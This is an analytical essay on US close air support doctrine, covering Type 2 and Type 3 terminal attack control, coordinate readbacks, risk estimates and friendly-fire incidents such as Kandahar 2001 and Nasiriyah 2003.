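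Another option is a weapon that can work with a less accurate target location. In the manual's example of Type 2 control with bomb on coordinate, enemy infantry are in a camouflaged trench under low cloud. The trench does not appear on the controller's digital imagery, so the controller works out a six-figure grid reference from a paper map. The controller accepts this rough location because the aircraft have GPS-guided bombs that can burst in the air, and an air burst would do far more harm to men in a trench than to a tank.

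Adding digits to a grid reference does not make it more accurate. A ten-figure reference from a sensor with a 50-metre error may still be 50 metres out. Accuracy also depends on the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that a tool capable of Category I accuracy may not achieve it for a vehicle in a field that its imagery shows poorly, and that an aircraft's targeting pod may be less accurate than usual on a bunker or trench.

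### The strike of 5 December 2001

Giving an aircrew precise coordinates for the wrong place is more dangerous than giving them imprecise coordinates for the target. On 5 December 2001, north of Kandahar, a B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound JDAM on the American and Afghan force it was supporting. *Defense Department Report, December 5*, an account of that day's Pentagon briefing, says the bomb killed three US Special Forces soldiers and five Afghan fighters. Dawn's *Karzai lucky to be alive* (2002) reported that Hamid Karzai, soon to be Afghanistan's interim leader, was among dozens of injured.

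The troops had wanted to hit Taliban fighters on ridges across a river. The Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* reports that an Air Force controller calculated the distance to the enemy but radioed the coordinates of his own position to the bomber. He had changed the batteries in his GPS receiver, which displays its own location after a battery change, and had not re-entered the target.

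StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2002) reports that the controller had already worked out a location in degrees, minutes and seconds for Navy jets, and then had to recalculate it in decimal degrees for the B-52. That would explain why he was using the receiver again so late. StrategyPage is a weaker source than the newspapers, so this detail is less certain than the battery change.

The battery explanation is plausible, and Time's *the curse of friendly fire* repeats it years later. But these accounts may all go back to the same few people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Dawn was relaying a Washington Post story that cited one Pentagon source, and the Los Angeles Times credits unnamed defence officials.

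The Pentagon briefing put the explosion about 100 metres from the friendly troops, which also fits badly, because a bomb sent to the receiver's own position should have landed almost on top of the controller. He may have been standing apart from the others, or the first day's figure may have been rough. ARSOF History's *MSG Jefferson D. Davis*, a US Army page about one of the dead, says that the B-52's ordnance "struck his position".

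Reading the numbers back from notes or from the weapon would not have caught this error, because both would have matched what the controller sent.

Line 8 might not have exposed the mistake, because it gives the friendly position relative to the target. If the controller at the wood made the same mistake and sent the company's grid, 384 256, as the target, with friendly troops "South 900", the brief would still look consistent. The crew would plot the company at 384 247, nearly a kilometre south of its real position.

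The crew must check the target against the area where it expects the enemy. This check could catch the mistake, but only if the crew knows from another source where the friendly troops are. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise controllers to avoid passing friendly grid references where possible, and otherwise to use no more than six figures. The advice presumably reduces the chance that somebody enters a friendly position as a target, but it also withholds the grid reference that would let a crew recognise one.

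A readback does address the error when the crew has found the target with its own sensor and reads out the coordinates that sensor gives. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require this of capable aircraft when the controller and crew have agreed on the target before the brief and line 6 says only "from your tally", meaning the target the crew has in sight. In other bomb-on-target attacks, a controller who sees much room for confusion may ask for the sensor's coordinates and should then plot them. Because these coordinates do not come from the controller's receiver, a large difference between the two sets would show that something was wrong. The check requires the crew to see the target, so a bomber releasing through cloud cannot use it.

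Crews can also put a friendly position into the system themselves. On 22 June 2003 a B-52 bombed US Marines in Djibouti and killed one. A confidential Air Force report obtained by the Washington Times (2004) found that the navigators had moved their cross hairs onto a friendly position and then failed to confirm they had the correct target. The report blamed the crew alone, although the Air Force later opened a second investigation. A readback from the weapon or aircraft system could catch this error if the crew gave the readback after the cross hairs moved. If the cross hairs moved after the readback, the protection would have to come from the rule that crews may not change coordinates they have read back.

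### Agreement on the wrong people

Correlation establishes that the controller and the aircrew mean the same object, but positive identification is needed to establish that the object is an enemy. The controller and aircrew can correctly correlate on a target that is actually a civilian family.

CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, found that about half of all US-caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification, meaning that forces attacked civilians they mistook for a military target. CNA distinguishes this from attacks on genuine military targets that also hit civilians nobody had noticed.

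CNA does not give the number of incidents behind this figure, the years it covers or the rule for choosing between causes when an incident had several. The figure covers all US weapons, including sniper rifles and artillery, so it does not give the share for close air support, or for any one type of control or method of attack. The share could also be quite different in a war between regular armies, because in Afghanistan the enemy often wore no uniform.

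The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that failed identification is the primary cause of collateral damage. This is compatible with CNA's figure, although it sounds stronger, because the Joint Chiefs count civilians attacked by mistake as collateral damage, while CNA treats those cases separately.

In one of CNA's cases, identification failed even though everyone was watching the right vehicles. On 21 February 2010, in Uruzgan province, a Predator drone's crew watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours and described them to a US Special Forces team as a threat. Analysts elsewhere, studying the same video, gave less aggressive descriptions. They also reported children, but that report never reached the team. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles, and stopped when the pilots saw people in brightly coloured clothes, which Afghan women often wear. The attack caused 23 civilian casualties.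 More careful correlation would have made no difference, because the helicopters attacked the vehicles they had been sent to attack.

CNA also reports that friendly fire accounted for 19 of 109 US casualties, or 17 per cent, in major combat in Iraq in 2003. That percentage depends heavily on a single series of attacks at Nasiriyah, in which CNA says aircraft killed at least ten Marines. If the totals count deaths, leaving out those ten reduces the share to about 9 per cent.

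CNA credits measures taken before the moment of attack with reducing civilian casualties in Afghanistan. From 2009, the NATO-led force there put more effort into learning what normal civilian activity looked like in an area, so that soldiers would be less likely to mistake it for a threat. It also planned operations so that soldiers would have fewer decisions to make under pressure. Civilian casualties caused by the force fell over time, and CNA found no apparent loss of effectiveness. Several changes happened together, including new guidance and better training, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the fall.

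## Type 3: one clearance for several attacks within set limits

Under Type 3, the controller permits a series of attacks in advance, so the controller's information about the target and friendly troops must remain correct until the last weapon falls.

Suppose the two vehicles at the wood turn out to be the front of a column. Twelve more have halted on an open road two kilometres from the company, and four jets are overhead. The controller could clear each pass separately, but the vehicles might scatter while the jets waited their turn on the radio. A single Type 3 clearance would let the jets attack as fast as they could line up.

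### The procedure

The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out nine steps for Type 3 control in 2014. As in Type 2, the controller starts with a live view of the target, either first-hand or through someone else. In Type 3, the supported unit's staff must also approve all the targeting data, whereas in Type 2 they check only information that comes from a single remote source. At the wood, the staff might know that a neighbouring unit's scouts have moved up to the road, while the controller might not.

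The controller then passes the game plan and the 9-line brief. After the ninth line, the controller gives the area in which the crews may attack, the time window and any other limits, such as attack headings or a specific set of targets. For the column, the controller might allow attacks only on armoured vehicles on the stretch of road between a bridge and a farm, from west to east, between 10 and 20 minutes past the hour.

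The crews check the location as in the other types, then read back the elevation, the location and the limits. The controller may not grant the clearance before this readback. The controller and crews then correlate the target. For a single vehicle, the controller has to be sure that the crew is looking at it. For a column, the crews presumably also have to know where it ends, and whether a lorry parked behind the last armoured vehicle is part of it.

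Once satisfied, the controller says "cleared to engage". If the passes are only for practice or show, the call is "Type 3, continue dry". The crew says "commencing engagement" before the first release and "engagement complete" at the end. In between, the controller follows the attacks by eye, radio and data link, and the crew need not call again unless the controller asks.

After the "commencing engagement" call, a controller who wants to change the type of control should abort the attack and brief the crews again. If civilian cars drove in among the column after the fourth bomb, for example, the controller could not just announce that Type 2 now applied to the remaining vehicles.

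### What the controller gives up and keeps

While the jets attack the column, the crews, not the controller, decide within the limits when each attack begins, how many there will be and which vehicle is next. They also judge whether a damaged vehicle needs a second bomb. In the example of the B-52 that bombs a tree line for half an hour, the controller names two kinds of bomb and says that the commander wants to disrupt the enemy. The crew then varies the bombs and the interval between them.

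The controller has already decided, on the commander's authority, which enemy force the aircraft may attack, by which method, where, when and from which directions. The B-52, for instance, may attack only on headings between 020 and 070 degrees. The tree line runs at about 051 degrees, so the aircraft flies along the trees, with the friendly company off to the side, to the south-east.

As in Type 2, the controller should still try to see the aircraft, and keeps the power to abort throughout.

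A controller can hold back part of the permission until later. In another of the 2014 examples, six BRDMs (light armoured scout cars) and some infantry are approaching an airfield, and two Cobra attack helicopters have a five-minute window to attack them. An anti-aircraft gun stands about 1,500 metres south of the vehicles. At first the helicopters may fire only guided missiles, from a position 3,200 metres from the target. Two minutes into the window, the controller tells them that artillery has suppressed the anti-aircraft gun, and they may then move closer and use rockets and guns.

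The helicopters must also stay north of a grid line 900 metres south of the target, which keeps them at least 600 metres from the gun. The controller tells the crews to divide the vehicles between them from north to south. Here the controller gives up control over each missile but still makes the decision that exposes the crews to the most danger.

Type 3 reduces oversight only slightly when the reasons for the first attack also justify the later ones. This is usually the case with twelve armoured vehicles in a row on an empty road. On a village street, each vehicle may have different people beside it, and the controller could not have considered all of them when giving the clearance.

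### How much radio traffic it saves

In a hypothetical mission, four aircraft make two attacks each. Type 2 would take eight exchanges, each consisting of a call and its answer, because every attack needs an "in" call and a "cleared hot". Type 3 would take three, because the crew acknowledges one clearance and the controller acknowledges "commencing engagement" and "engagement complete". These counts leave out the brief, readbacks and correlation, which both types require.

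| | Type 2, aircraft attack one at a time | Type 2, all four attack together | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges for eight attacks | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Exchanges if the controller also asks for "IP inbound" on each run under Type 2 | 16 | 4 | 3 |
| Times the controller permits a release | 8 | 2 | 1 |

Type 3 saves the most exchanges when aircraft attack singly, and the saving grows with the number of attacks. With sixteen attacks, the first column would show 16 and 32 exchanges, while Type 3 would still need three. If the whole formation attacks together, however, one "cleared hot" covers every aircraft, and Type 2 may need fewer exchanges than Type 3.

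Eight single attacks in ten minutes average one every 75 seconds. A controller could probably handle an "in" and a "cleared hot" in that time, but would have little left for the company commander, the artillery or another flight. Even under Type 3, if a soldier on the ground is aiming a laser to guide the bombs, the crew and the soldier must still talk on every run to start the laser at the right moment.

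The controller can also refuse clearance at each of the eight "in" calls. Under Type 3 the controller can still interrupt, but has to notice the problem without a call from the crew to prompt a check.

### The Razor 11 clearance

The Joint Chiefs of Staff illustrated Type 3 in 2003 with a scripted attack on a company of mechanised infantry, who travel in armoured vehicles. A reconnaissance team has spotted the company approaching from 15 kilometres north of the supported commander. A river separates the two sides, and the commander and staff are confident that they know where their own troops are. A flight of AV-8 jump jets, call sign Razor 11, has confirmed the sighting with its sensors. The staff judge the risk of friendly fire to be low and authorise Type 3.

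The controller gives the flight a run from a point named Mazda to a target nine nautical miles due north, keeping it to the right (east) of the direct line. The target is a mechanised company in the open at grid NB 922556, at an elevation of 450 feet. The laser code is 1111, friendly troops are 3,000 metres to the south-east, and the flight is to exit south to Mazda. The controller then clears the flight to engage from 45 to 55 minutes past the hour, only north of the river, and asks for a report when it has finished.

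The flight next talks to the reconnaissance team, call sign Cobra, which will point the laser. The team says the target is on the north side of the river, 100 metres west of a bridge. The crew reports seeing a brown suspension bridge and a staging area with vehicles parked in rows. The team confirms the target, gives an attack heading of 300 to 320 degrees and says the laser will be on the southernmost vehicle.

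| Limit | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Razor 11 only | Attacks by any other aircraft overhead |
| 45 to 55 minutes past the hour | Weapons that hit earlier or later |
| North of the river | Everything on the friendly side |
| A mechanised company in the open | The bridge, buildings and civilian vehicles |
| Grid NB 922556, 100 metres west of the bridge | A different enemy force elsewhere north of the river |
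| Right of the line from Mazda | Approaches from the west |
| Heading 300 to 320 degrees | Final runs from anywhere but the south-east |
| Laser code 1111 | Bombs following another unit's laser |
| Exit south to Mazda | Flying on over enemy territory after the attack |

Nothing limits the number of attacks or bombs. The area has a southern edge at the river but no northern one. If half the company drove three kilometres north at minute 48, the order to attack north of the river would allow the jets to follow, but the grid reference and the description of the staging area would suggest otherwise. A pilot would probably ask the controller, but an autonomous weapon would need the answer in its instructions.

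The script also falls short of the manual's procedure. The crew must read back every restriction, but it reads back only the elevation, the grid and later the time window, not the order to stay north of the river. The controller is supposed to wait until the crew understands the target area, but gives the clearance before the crew has talked to the reconnaissance team about which vehicles are the target. This may be reasonable, because the jets' sensors had already picked up the company.

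The Joint Chiefs of Staff corrected the order in their 2014 version of Razor 11. The aircraft are two A-10s, and the nearest friendly troops are only 1,100 metres away. An observer asks one crew how many vehicles it can see and the other how they are parked. The crews count five, and the observer tells them those five are the target. Only then does the controller say "cleared to engage". "Those five vehicles" is a much tighter limit than "a mechanised company", because the crew can count them. The crew still fails to read back one restriction, a ban on attacking from north to south. The examples are illustrations, not rules, but a controller who learned from them could get used to accepting incomplete readbacks.

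### Where the friendly troops are

A more serious problem is that the 2003 script appears to give conflicting positions for the nearest friendly troops. Line 8 puts them 3,000 metres south-east of the target, but the controller then puts the reconnaissance team 3,000 metres south. The team says its laser points along 270 degrees, or due west, which would put it east of the target. These could be separate groups, but the matching distances suggest that the friendly troops and the team are the same people.

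The direction of the troops from the target affects the safety of every attack. If they are 3,000 metres to the south-east, a jet on a heading of 315 degrees would fly straight over them. At the same distance, a jet on any permitted heading passes at least 1,900 metres from troops due south and at least 1,500 metres from troops due east. In a Type 2 attack, the controller could notice the problem on the first run and refuse clearance for the second. Under Type 3, the crew could repeat the same run for ten minutes without breaking any limit.

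The later version removes the contradiction by placing the friendly troops and the observer 1,100 metres to the south, with the laser pointing due north.

Even when the friendly position is correct, it can become out of date during the window. A rough test is to divide the distance between friendly troops and the target by the length of the window. The result is the speed at which the troops would have to travel to reach the target before the permission runs out:

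v = d / T

In the 2003 Razor 11 example, the required speed is 3,000 metres in ten minutes, or 18 kilometres an hour, which a vehicle could manage but soldiers on foot could not. It is 6.6 kilometres an hour, a slow jog, in the 2014 version and 24 kilometres an hour in the helicopter example.

In the B-52 example, that speed is only 3.4 kilometres an hour, slower than a normal walk. The friendly company plans to assault across the river as soon as the bombing ends. If some soldiers set off early, they could be among the trees while the bomber is still dropping bombs, so the safety of the clearance depends on the commander's control over when the company moves.

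The test understates the danger, because fragments and stray bombs reach people some distance from the target. But it does show that the length of the window and the distance to friendly troops have to be set together. Cutting the window at the wood from ten minutes to five would double the speed a friendly patrol needed to reach the column in time.

### Type 3 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq

Type 3 had its heaviest reported use during the advance on Baghdad. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Armed Overwatch* (2008) says that coalition aircraft struck 15,592 aim points in missions labelled "kill box interdiction/close air support" during the month of major combat, 79 per cent of the air attack effort. A kill box is a defined block of ground and airspace in which aircraft can attack with little further coordination. The article describes "much" of this effort as Type 3, with controllers clearing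 aircraft to drop in a certain area for a specified time.

The figure counts aim points, the places where weapons are meant to hit, rather than Type 3 attacks. A jet that bombed four vehicles on one clearance would add four to the total. The magazine gives no separate number for Type 3.

The label also covers two different missions. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, most of the early sorties hit targets tens or even hundreds of miles beyond the front. Those attacks were interdiction, which means stopping enemy forces before they reach the battle, and few if any friendly troops were nearby for a controller to protect. Commanders limited traditional close air support because they preferred to destroy Iraqi units before those units met the ground force. Type 3 attacks close to friendly troops could therefore be a small part of the total.

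For the same reason, the 15,592 aim points cannot show how safe Type 3 was. That would require knowing how many Type 3 clearances were given near friendly troops and how many of those led to friendly fire. A low friendly fire rate across all the missions might only mean that most kill boxes had no friendly troops in them.

Information about results was also poor. A late-2003 review by the US Army's liaison unit at the air operations centre praised the amount of air support but complained that the ground force did not receive timely, standardised reports of what the bombs had destroyed. Lieutenant General T. Michael Moseley, who commanded the air campaign, had said during the fighting that it was not important at that point to account for who had killed which vehicle. Missing reports matter more for Type 3 than for the other types, because a controller who is not following each attack depends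 on the crews to learn what they hit.

By 2008, blanket clearances had become very rare. Master Sergeant Thomas Gorski, who trained controllers, told the magazine that in a dense place like Iraq "You really want control". Aircraft also had far less to bomb, so a clearance for several attacks had little use. In 2004 they flew 20,787 close air support sorties over Iraq and Afghanistan and dropped 371 bombs, about one for every 56 sorties.

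### The A-10 attack near Nasiriyah

On 23 March 2003, US Marines were fighting for two bridges at Nasiriyah in southern Iraq, on the route to Baghdad. Charlie Company of the 1st Battalion, 2nd Marines had taken the northern bridge, over the Saddam Canal, and was under heavy Iraqi fire. The company had no air controller. According to the NZ Herald, a captain from Bravo Company acted as controller instead, but was in the city and could not see the open ground by the canal.

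Reports differ on how the aircraft came to be there. The Southeast Missourian's *Communication breakdown blamed for friendly fire incident* says that Charlie Company had asked for air support and two A-10s responded. Lowry (2004), in *The Battle of An Nasiriyah*, writes that the A-10s arrived overhead "looking for work". Both may be true, since a company's request can reach aircraft that have no other task.

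The controller did not know that Charlie Company had moved north of the canal, and he cleared the A-10s to attack its vehicles north of the bridge, believing they were Iraqi. According to Lowry, the A-10s dropped eight 500-pound bombs, fired three Maverick guided missiles and made several runs with their 30-millimetre guns. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Details ‘Friendly Fire’ Casualties in Deadly Battle*, based on parts of the military's investigation, describes 15 minutes of attacks that ended with the destruction of two amphibious assault vehicles, the Marines' armoured carriers. The pilots stopped when somebody finally told them to cease fire.

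#### Who approved it

The NZ Herald reports that the controller's immediate commander had cleared him to call in air power. The investigators concluded that the controller should also have consulted the battalion commander, who would have known that American troops were in the strike area.

The immediate commander who gave the approval was presumably Bravo Company's. If so, his own company was not at the place under attack, and he was in a poor position to accept a risk on Charlie Company's behalf.

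Whether this was a Type 3 clearance is uncertain. The controller could see neither the vehicles nor the ground around them, and the aircraft made repeated passes for a quarter of an hour, which fits Type 3. But Salon's *Friendly fire* (2004) reports that, according to the inquiry board, the pilots had been repeatedly "cleared hot", the call for single attacks. That wording may not settle the matter, because although controllers were already using Type 3 during the invasion, the Joint Chiefs of Staff published the manual that ties each call to a type in September 2003, more than five months after the attack.

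The controller was wrong about Charlie Company's position before the first pass. If he cleared each pass separately, the extra clearances did not help, because he learned nothing between them that changed his mind. If he gave one permission for all of them, that mistake lasted for 15 minutes.

#### The disputed casualties

Eighteen Marines died and 17 were wounded in the fighting around the canal that day. The NZ Herald reports that investigators found only 13 Marines were involved in the friendly fire, of whom ten died and three were wounded. The investigators found it almost impossible to determine what caused these casualties, because the company was also under Iraqi fire.

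Salon reports a different finding from the same inquiry, that laboratory tests showed the jets killed no Marines and wounded only one. It adds that almost every eyewitness contradicts this. CBS News' *Friendly Fire Marred Iraq 'Battle'* cites officials who put the number killed at up to ten. CNA's later claim that air attacks killed at least ten is therefore stronger than the investigation supports.

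The evidence allows for any number from zero to ten, or perhaps more. Fragments of an American shell in a body would be strong evidence that American fire hit that person, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it didn't, especially in wrecked vehicles that both sides had hit. The Southeast Missourian reports that a lack of video also hampered the inquiry.

There was also a dispute over blame. The U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) cites poor communications and a changing battle plan, and reports that the pilots acted appropriately on the information they had. Salon says that the board, overseen by an Air Force brigadier general, blamed the deaths on a "poorly oriented" Marine controller. An Air Force general clearing Air Force pilots may invite suspicion, but the other accounts support the main point, that the controller permitted attacks on vehicles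 he thought were Iraqi. They do not settle whether pilots who came close enough to use their guns should have recognised American vehicles.

#### What would have stopped it

The clearance at Nasiriyah already had a geographic limit, since the controller directed the attacks north of the bridge. But Charlie Company had crossed the canal, so the limit sent the aircraft towards the company. The river in the Razor 11 example is the same kind of limit, and it protects friendly units only while none of them are on the far side. Pilots can easily see a canal and will rarely cross it by accident, but seeing it doesn't tell them whether the controller is still right about who is beyond it.

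A call to the battalion commander might have exposed the mistake. The Joint Chiefs of Staff now require staff approval of all targeting data for Type 3, which the 2003 procedure did not. But the call would have helped only if the battalion knew where Charlie Company was. The investigators believed that the battalion commander knew, but the Los Angeles Times reports that commanders became confused about the location of American troops when units lost communication. The investigators may have been too confident about what he would have said in the middle of the fighting.

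Better correlation also had a fair chance of preventing the attack. An amphibious assault vehicle is a large tracked carrier with a bow like a boat's, and a Marine controller would have recognized one from a description. If he had asked the pilots for the vehicles' shape and number, as the observer does in the 2014 version of Razor 11, their answer might have made him stop the attack. That depends on what the pilots could make out from a fast aircraft over a battle.

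Limiting the clearance to "pickup trucks with guns" instead of "vehicles north of the bridge" would have protected the Marines by excluding their vehicles. But a controller can describe the enemy that narrowly only if somebody has seen it, and this controller had no live view of the area. The 2014 procedure would have required him to get one from an observer or a sensor before clearing any attack.

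A time window would have limited the damage without correcting the mistake. With a ten-minute window, the pilots would have had to stop about five minutes sooner unless the controller renewed the permission. He probably would have renewed it, because he still believed the vehicles were Iraqi.

A controller with Charlie Company would have been the most direct safeguard. He would have seen whose vehicles the A-10s were attacking and, if his radio worked, could have stopped them after the first pass at the latest.

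## How the type is chosen, and how its meaning has changed since 1995

Commanders choose the type of control after a tactical risk assessment, in which they judge how likely an attack is to hurt friendly troops or civilians and how much of that risk they will accept. The assessment depends on what they know about who is where. The controller at Nasiriyah did not know that Charlie Company had crossed the canal, so he would have misjudged the danger under any type of control.

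### What the commander weighs

Most of that information comes from what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call battle tracking, which means continuously keeping an accurate picture of friendly and enemy positions, planned targets and the airspace. In a company, this may amount to a marked map and the commander's memory of the last few radio reports, while higher headquarters combine many sources on computers. The controller needs the same reports as everyone else, because a controller whose map is an hour old will clear attacks based on where forces were an hour earlier.

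The supported commander and staff then consider the factors below. The right-hand column applies them to the company at the wood, with invented details.

| Factor | At the wood |
|---|---|
| Training of the unit and its staff, and confidence in them | The controller has worked with this commander for months |
| Age of the information, and what is missing | A neighbouring platoon last reported 20 minutes ago |
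| Communications | The radio link to battalion works, with gaps |
| Positions of friendly troops, civilians and the enemy | The company knows its own position; a farm behind the wood may have people in it |
| Threat to the troops and to the aircraft | The vehicles are firing on the company; nobody has reported enemy missiles |
| Target information | The controller can see both vehicles, which are stationary and easy to mark with smoke |
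| Weapons available | The jets carry 500-pound bombs; the company is 900 metres from the target |

The Joint Chiefs of Staff give these factors no weights or scores, so two careful commanders could choose different types of control in the same situation. They list missing information separately from old information, which is sensible because an empty space on the map may mean that nobody is there or only that nobody has reported.

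If the jets at the wood belong to an ally whose pilots speak little English, and they carry unguided bombs, the commander may want the controller to watch every run. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list language barriers and lack of confidence in an aircraft or its crew as reasons to use Type 1. If the attack comes at night with GPS-guided bombs, Type 2 fits better, because the controller cannot see the aircraft and would learn little from watching them anyway. Type 3 becomes reasonable when the targets are twelve armoured vehicles on an open road and the nearest friendly troops are two kilometres away and staying put.

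The controller can often reduce the danger without changing the type. The Joint Chiefs of Staff suggest using a smaller or more precise weapon, delaying the fuze to limit flying fragments, or moving the aim point away from the nearest civilians. The controller can also choose an attack heading that carries any miss away from them. At the wood, moving the aim point a few metres away from the farm might protect the people there better than having the controller watch the jet.

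Some strikes also have a formal collateral damage estimate. Only a certified analyst may produce it, and a commander at the level set by the rules of engagement must approve it. Aircraft guns and rockets of 105 millimetres or less do not need one, because their danger comes from where the rounds scatter rather than from the blast. The method leaves out weapon malfunctions, secondary explosions and "unknown transients", meaning people who turn up unexpectedly. An estimate made before a ten-minute Type 3 window therefore does not account for a family that drives into the area in the eighth minute.

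### What a 0.1 per cent risk means

The assessment uses the distance between the target and friendly troops to estimate the troops' probability of incapacitation, which is 0.1 per cent at the danger-close limit. In 2003 the Joint Chiefs of Staff also gave distances for a 10 per cent probability, and warned that terrain, buildings and trees can greatly raise or lower the actual figure.

The limit applies to one soldier and, presumably, to one weapon. Suppose a platoon of 30 is spread out at exactly that distance, and each soldier's chance is independent of the others'. The probability that a bomb incapacitates at least one of them is

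1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 3 per cent

For eight bombs, the exponent is 240 and the probability is about 21 per cent. At the 10 per cent distance, a single bomb would have a 96 per cent chance of incapacitating at least one soldier.

These figures are too high for most real platoons, because soldiers take cover and only some of them are at the nearest point. They still show that the number of bombs matters as much as the distance. A commander who initials a Type 3 engagement without limiting the number of bombs does not know how much risk they are accepting.

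### Who approves the type, and when it can change

The type of control is part of the mission that the supported commander approves. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2014 procedure, the staff recommends a type and the commander gives the controller guidance, which may let the controller choose the type under certain conditions. Senior commanders may forbid particular types. For instance, a commander worried about civilians in a crowded valley could rule out Type 3 there. The Joint Chiefs nevertheless want senior commanders to leave the decision to the lowest-level supported commander where they can.

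The type applies to a particular flight, so one controller may use two types at once. Helicopters firing from behind a ridge, where the controller cannot see them, might be under Type 2 while jets overhead are under Type 1 or Type 3.

A controller who wants to change the type should first coordinate with whoever approved the mission. In Types 1 and 2, the change must come before the crew's "in" call. After that call, or after "commencing engagement" in Type 3, a controller who still wants to change the type should abort the attack and brief the crew again.

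Suppose it gets too dark at the wood between the first and second passes for the controller to see the jets. Type 1 is now impossible, so the controller gets agreement to use Type 2 and tells the crew before it starts its next run. After the crew has called "in", a change would reach the pilot seconds before release, when there is no time to ask what it means.

In 2003 the Joint Chiefs of Staff let controllers change the type at any time within the commander's guidelines. The later rule, which requires approval for changes after a cut-off, is safer, but asking for approval takes time, so a busy controller might keep using a type that no longer suits the situation.

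### Before the three types

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 1995 edition has no chapter or heading for types of control. It covers the end of an attack under "final attack control", "clearance to drop/fire" and "abort procedures". It already contains much of the later procedure, including a standard briefing form, target marks, an "in" call and tables of risk-estimate distances.

The person who cleared aircraft to release weapons was called a terminal controller, and could do so only after "specific or general release" from the ground commander. The phrase suggests that a commander could already give one permission for several attacks. But that permission went from the commander to the controller, whereas a Type 3 clearance goes from the controller to the aircrew.

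In 1995 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed favourable weather as a condition for effective close air support. In 2003 they described good weather as helpful but no longer required, partly because aircraft could now release GPS-guided bombs through cloud. They introduced the three types of control to exploit advances such as these bombs, laser rangefinders and digital links. A controller who could send precise coordinates no longer always had to watch the aircraft, and the new procedures set out what to check instead.

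The Joint Chiefs of Staff also changed how they wrote about friendly fire. In 1995 they called it an "avoidable" side effect of war and wrote that all their procedures were intended to avoid it. By 2003 they wrote of reducing the risk. Different grades of control are of little use to a commander who expects to avoid friendly fire altogether, but one managing a risk may accept looser control where the risk is small.

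### The 2003 types as a scale of risk

The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in 2003 that each type "follows a set of procedures with associated risk." They did not say how much risk each type carried, but their other rules implied a ranking. Type 1 applied unless the controller announced another type. Type 3, which they called a "blanket" clearance, was for attacks with a low risk of friendly fire. A reader would naturally conclude that the most dangerous attacks called for Type 1.

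They also listed troops in contact as a case for Type 1, and told controllers to treat friendly troops within one kilometre of the enemy as in contact. But the Hog 11 script in the same edition described a Type 2 attack with troops in contact a kilometre from the target. So the order was already doubtful when the Joint Chiefs of Staff published it.

Another weakness of the Type 3 test was that it mentioned only friendly fire, even though the risk assessment covered civilians. Read literally, the test would have allowed a blanket clearance over a busy town as long as no friendly soldiers were nearby. The law of war and the rules of engagement still applied, but nothing in the wording reminded a commander of them.

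### What changed by 2014

The Joint Chiefs of Staff had dropped the link between type and risk by 2014, and wrote twice that specific levels of risk should not be associated with each type.

| | 2003 edition | 2014 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Link to risk | Each type has "associated risk" | No fixed level of risk for any type |
| If the controller says nothing | Type 1 applies | No default; the controller states the type in the game plan |
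| When to use Type 3 | The risk of friendly fire is low | The controller needs to clear several attacks in one engagement, within restrictions |
| Target information for Type 3 | No separate step | A live view, first-hand or through someone else |
| Troops in contact | An example for Type 1 | An example for Type 2 |
| Meaning of "troops in contact" | Friendly troops within one kilometre of the enemy | Friendly troops under effective fire |
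| Whether the crew must see the target | Yes, or a mark, in Type 1 | Depends on the method of attack |

The treatment of troops in contact changed most. Soldiers under fire are often close to the enemy and need help quickly. If the aircraft has satellite-guided bombs and the controller has good coordinates, making the pilot fly where the controller can see the jet may delay the attack without making it safer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff added that the call "troops in contact" does not dictate any particular type.

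The purpose of the risk assessment also changed. In 2003 the commander weighed the benefits and drawbacks of authorising a particular type of control. By 2014 the commander weighed the benefits and drawbacks of using close air support at all, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff noted "is not always the best option." The assessment still determined the type, but a commander who found the danger too great was now more clearly encouraged to call off the aircraft than to choose a stricter type.

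Under the 2014 definition, the type indicates to the crew how the controller intends to reduce the risk and whether the controller needs to control each attack. The type also "imposes no requirement on the aircrew." This is not quite true if taken literally, because the crew must still make the "in" call in Types 1 and 2, and in Type 1 it may have to change its attack so that the controller can see it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff probably meant that the type does not determine whether the crew must find the target, which now depends on the method of attack.

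The change may have come in stages. The Joint Chiefs of Staff published another edition in July 2009. According to their 2014 list of changes, they modified the discussion of bomb on target and bomb on coordinate, so both terms must already have been in the 2009 edition.

### Since 2014

The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued a newer edition of their close air support manual in 2019. The three types have remained in use since 2014, and the US Air Force's 2023 training rules still required controllers to practise all of them. An undated US Marine Corps lesson for future officers and controllers covers types of terminal control and methods of attack as separate topics. It also covers the game plan, which the Joint Chiefs added to the manual in 2014, so the lesson probably dates from that year or later.

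According to the *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-03, Counterland Operations*, the US Air Force removed the details of how to carry out close air support from its own doctrine on attacking ground forces because they restated existing text. The Air Force also added material on digitally aided close air support and on two new kinds of team for its air control parties.

NATO's manual for close air support goes back at least to *Tactics, Techniques and Procedures for Close Air Support Operations* (1999). Editions followed in February 2011 and April 2019, and by then NATO had widened the title to include air interdiction. NATO noted that the United States trains its controllers to a different standard from the alliance's. A Type 2 attack may therefore follow the same steps in two countries whose controllers were trained differently.

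NATO's current certification standard, *ATP-3.3.2.2* (2022), allows an immediate second attack by a single aircraft to count as another control if the first attack fails. Only one such repeat counts towards staying current.

These later documents still use the categories, but they do not show whether the 2014 warning against attaching risk to them remains in the same words. That warning is therefore best read as US doctrine in 2014.

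### What the numbers measure

The three types differ in two ways, so they do not form a single scale. Type 2 differs from Type 1 in what the controller must see, and Type 3 differs from Type 2 in how often the controller decides. For example, a controller on a hilltop who watches the jets and the target column throughout, but gives one clearance for all the attacks, is using Type 3 while seeing as much as Type 1 requires.

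The type number does not measure risk, partly because commanders choose the type with the risk in mind. Suppose they use Type 3 only for easy attacks, of which one in 10,000 hits the wrong people, and Type 1 for difficult ones, of which one in 1,000 does. The accident record would make Type 3 look ten times safer, even if Type 1 would have been safer for every one of those attacks. Comparing the types from accident records would therefore require attacks made in similar conditions.

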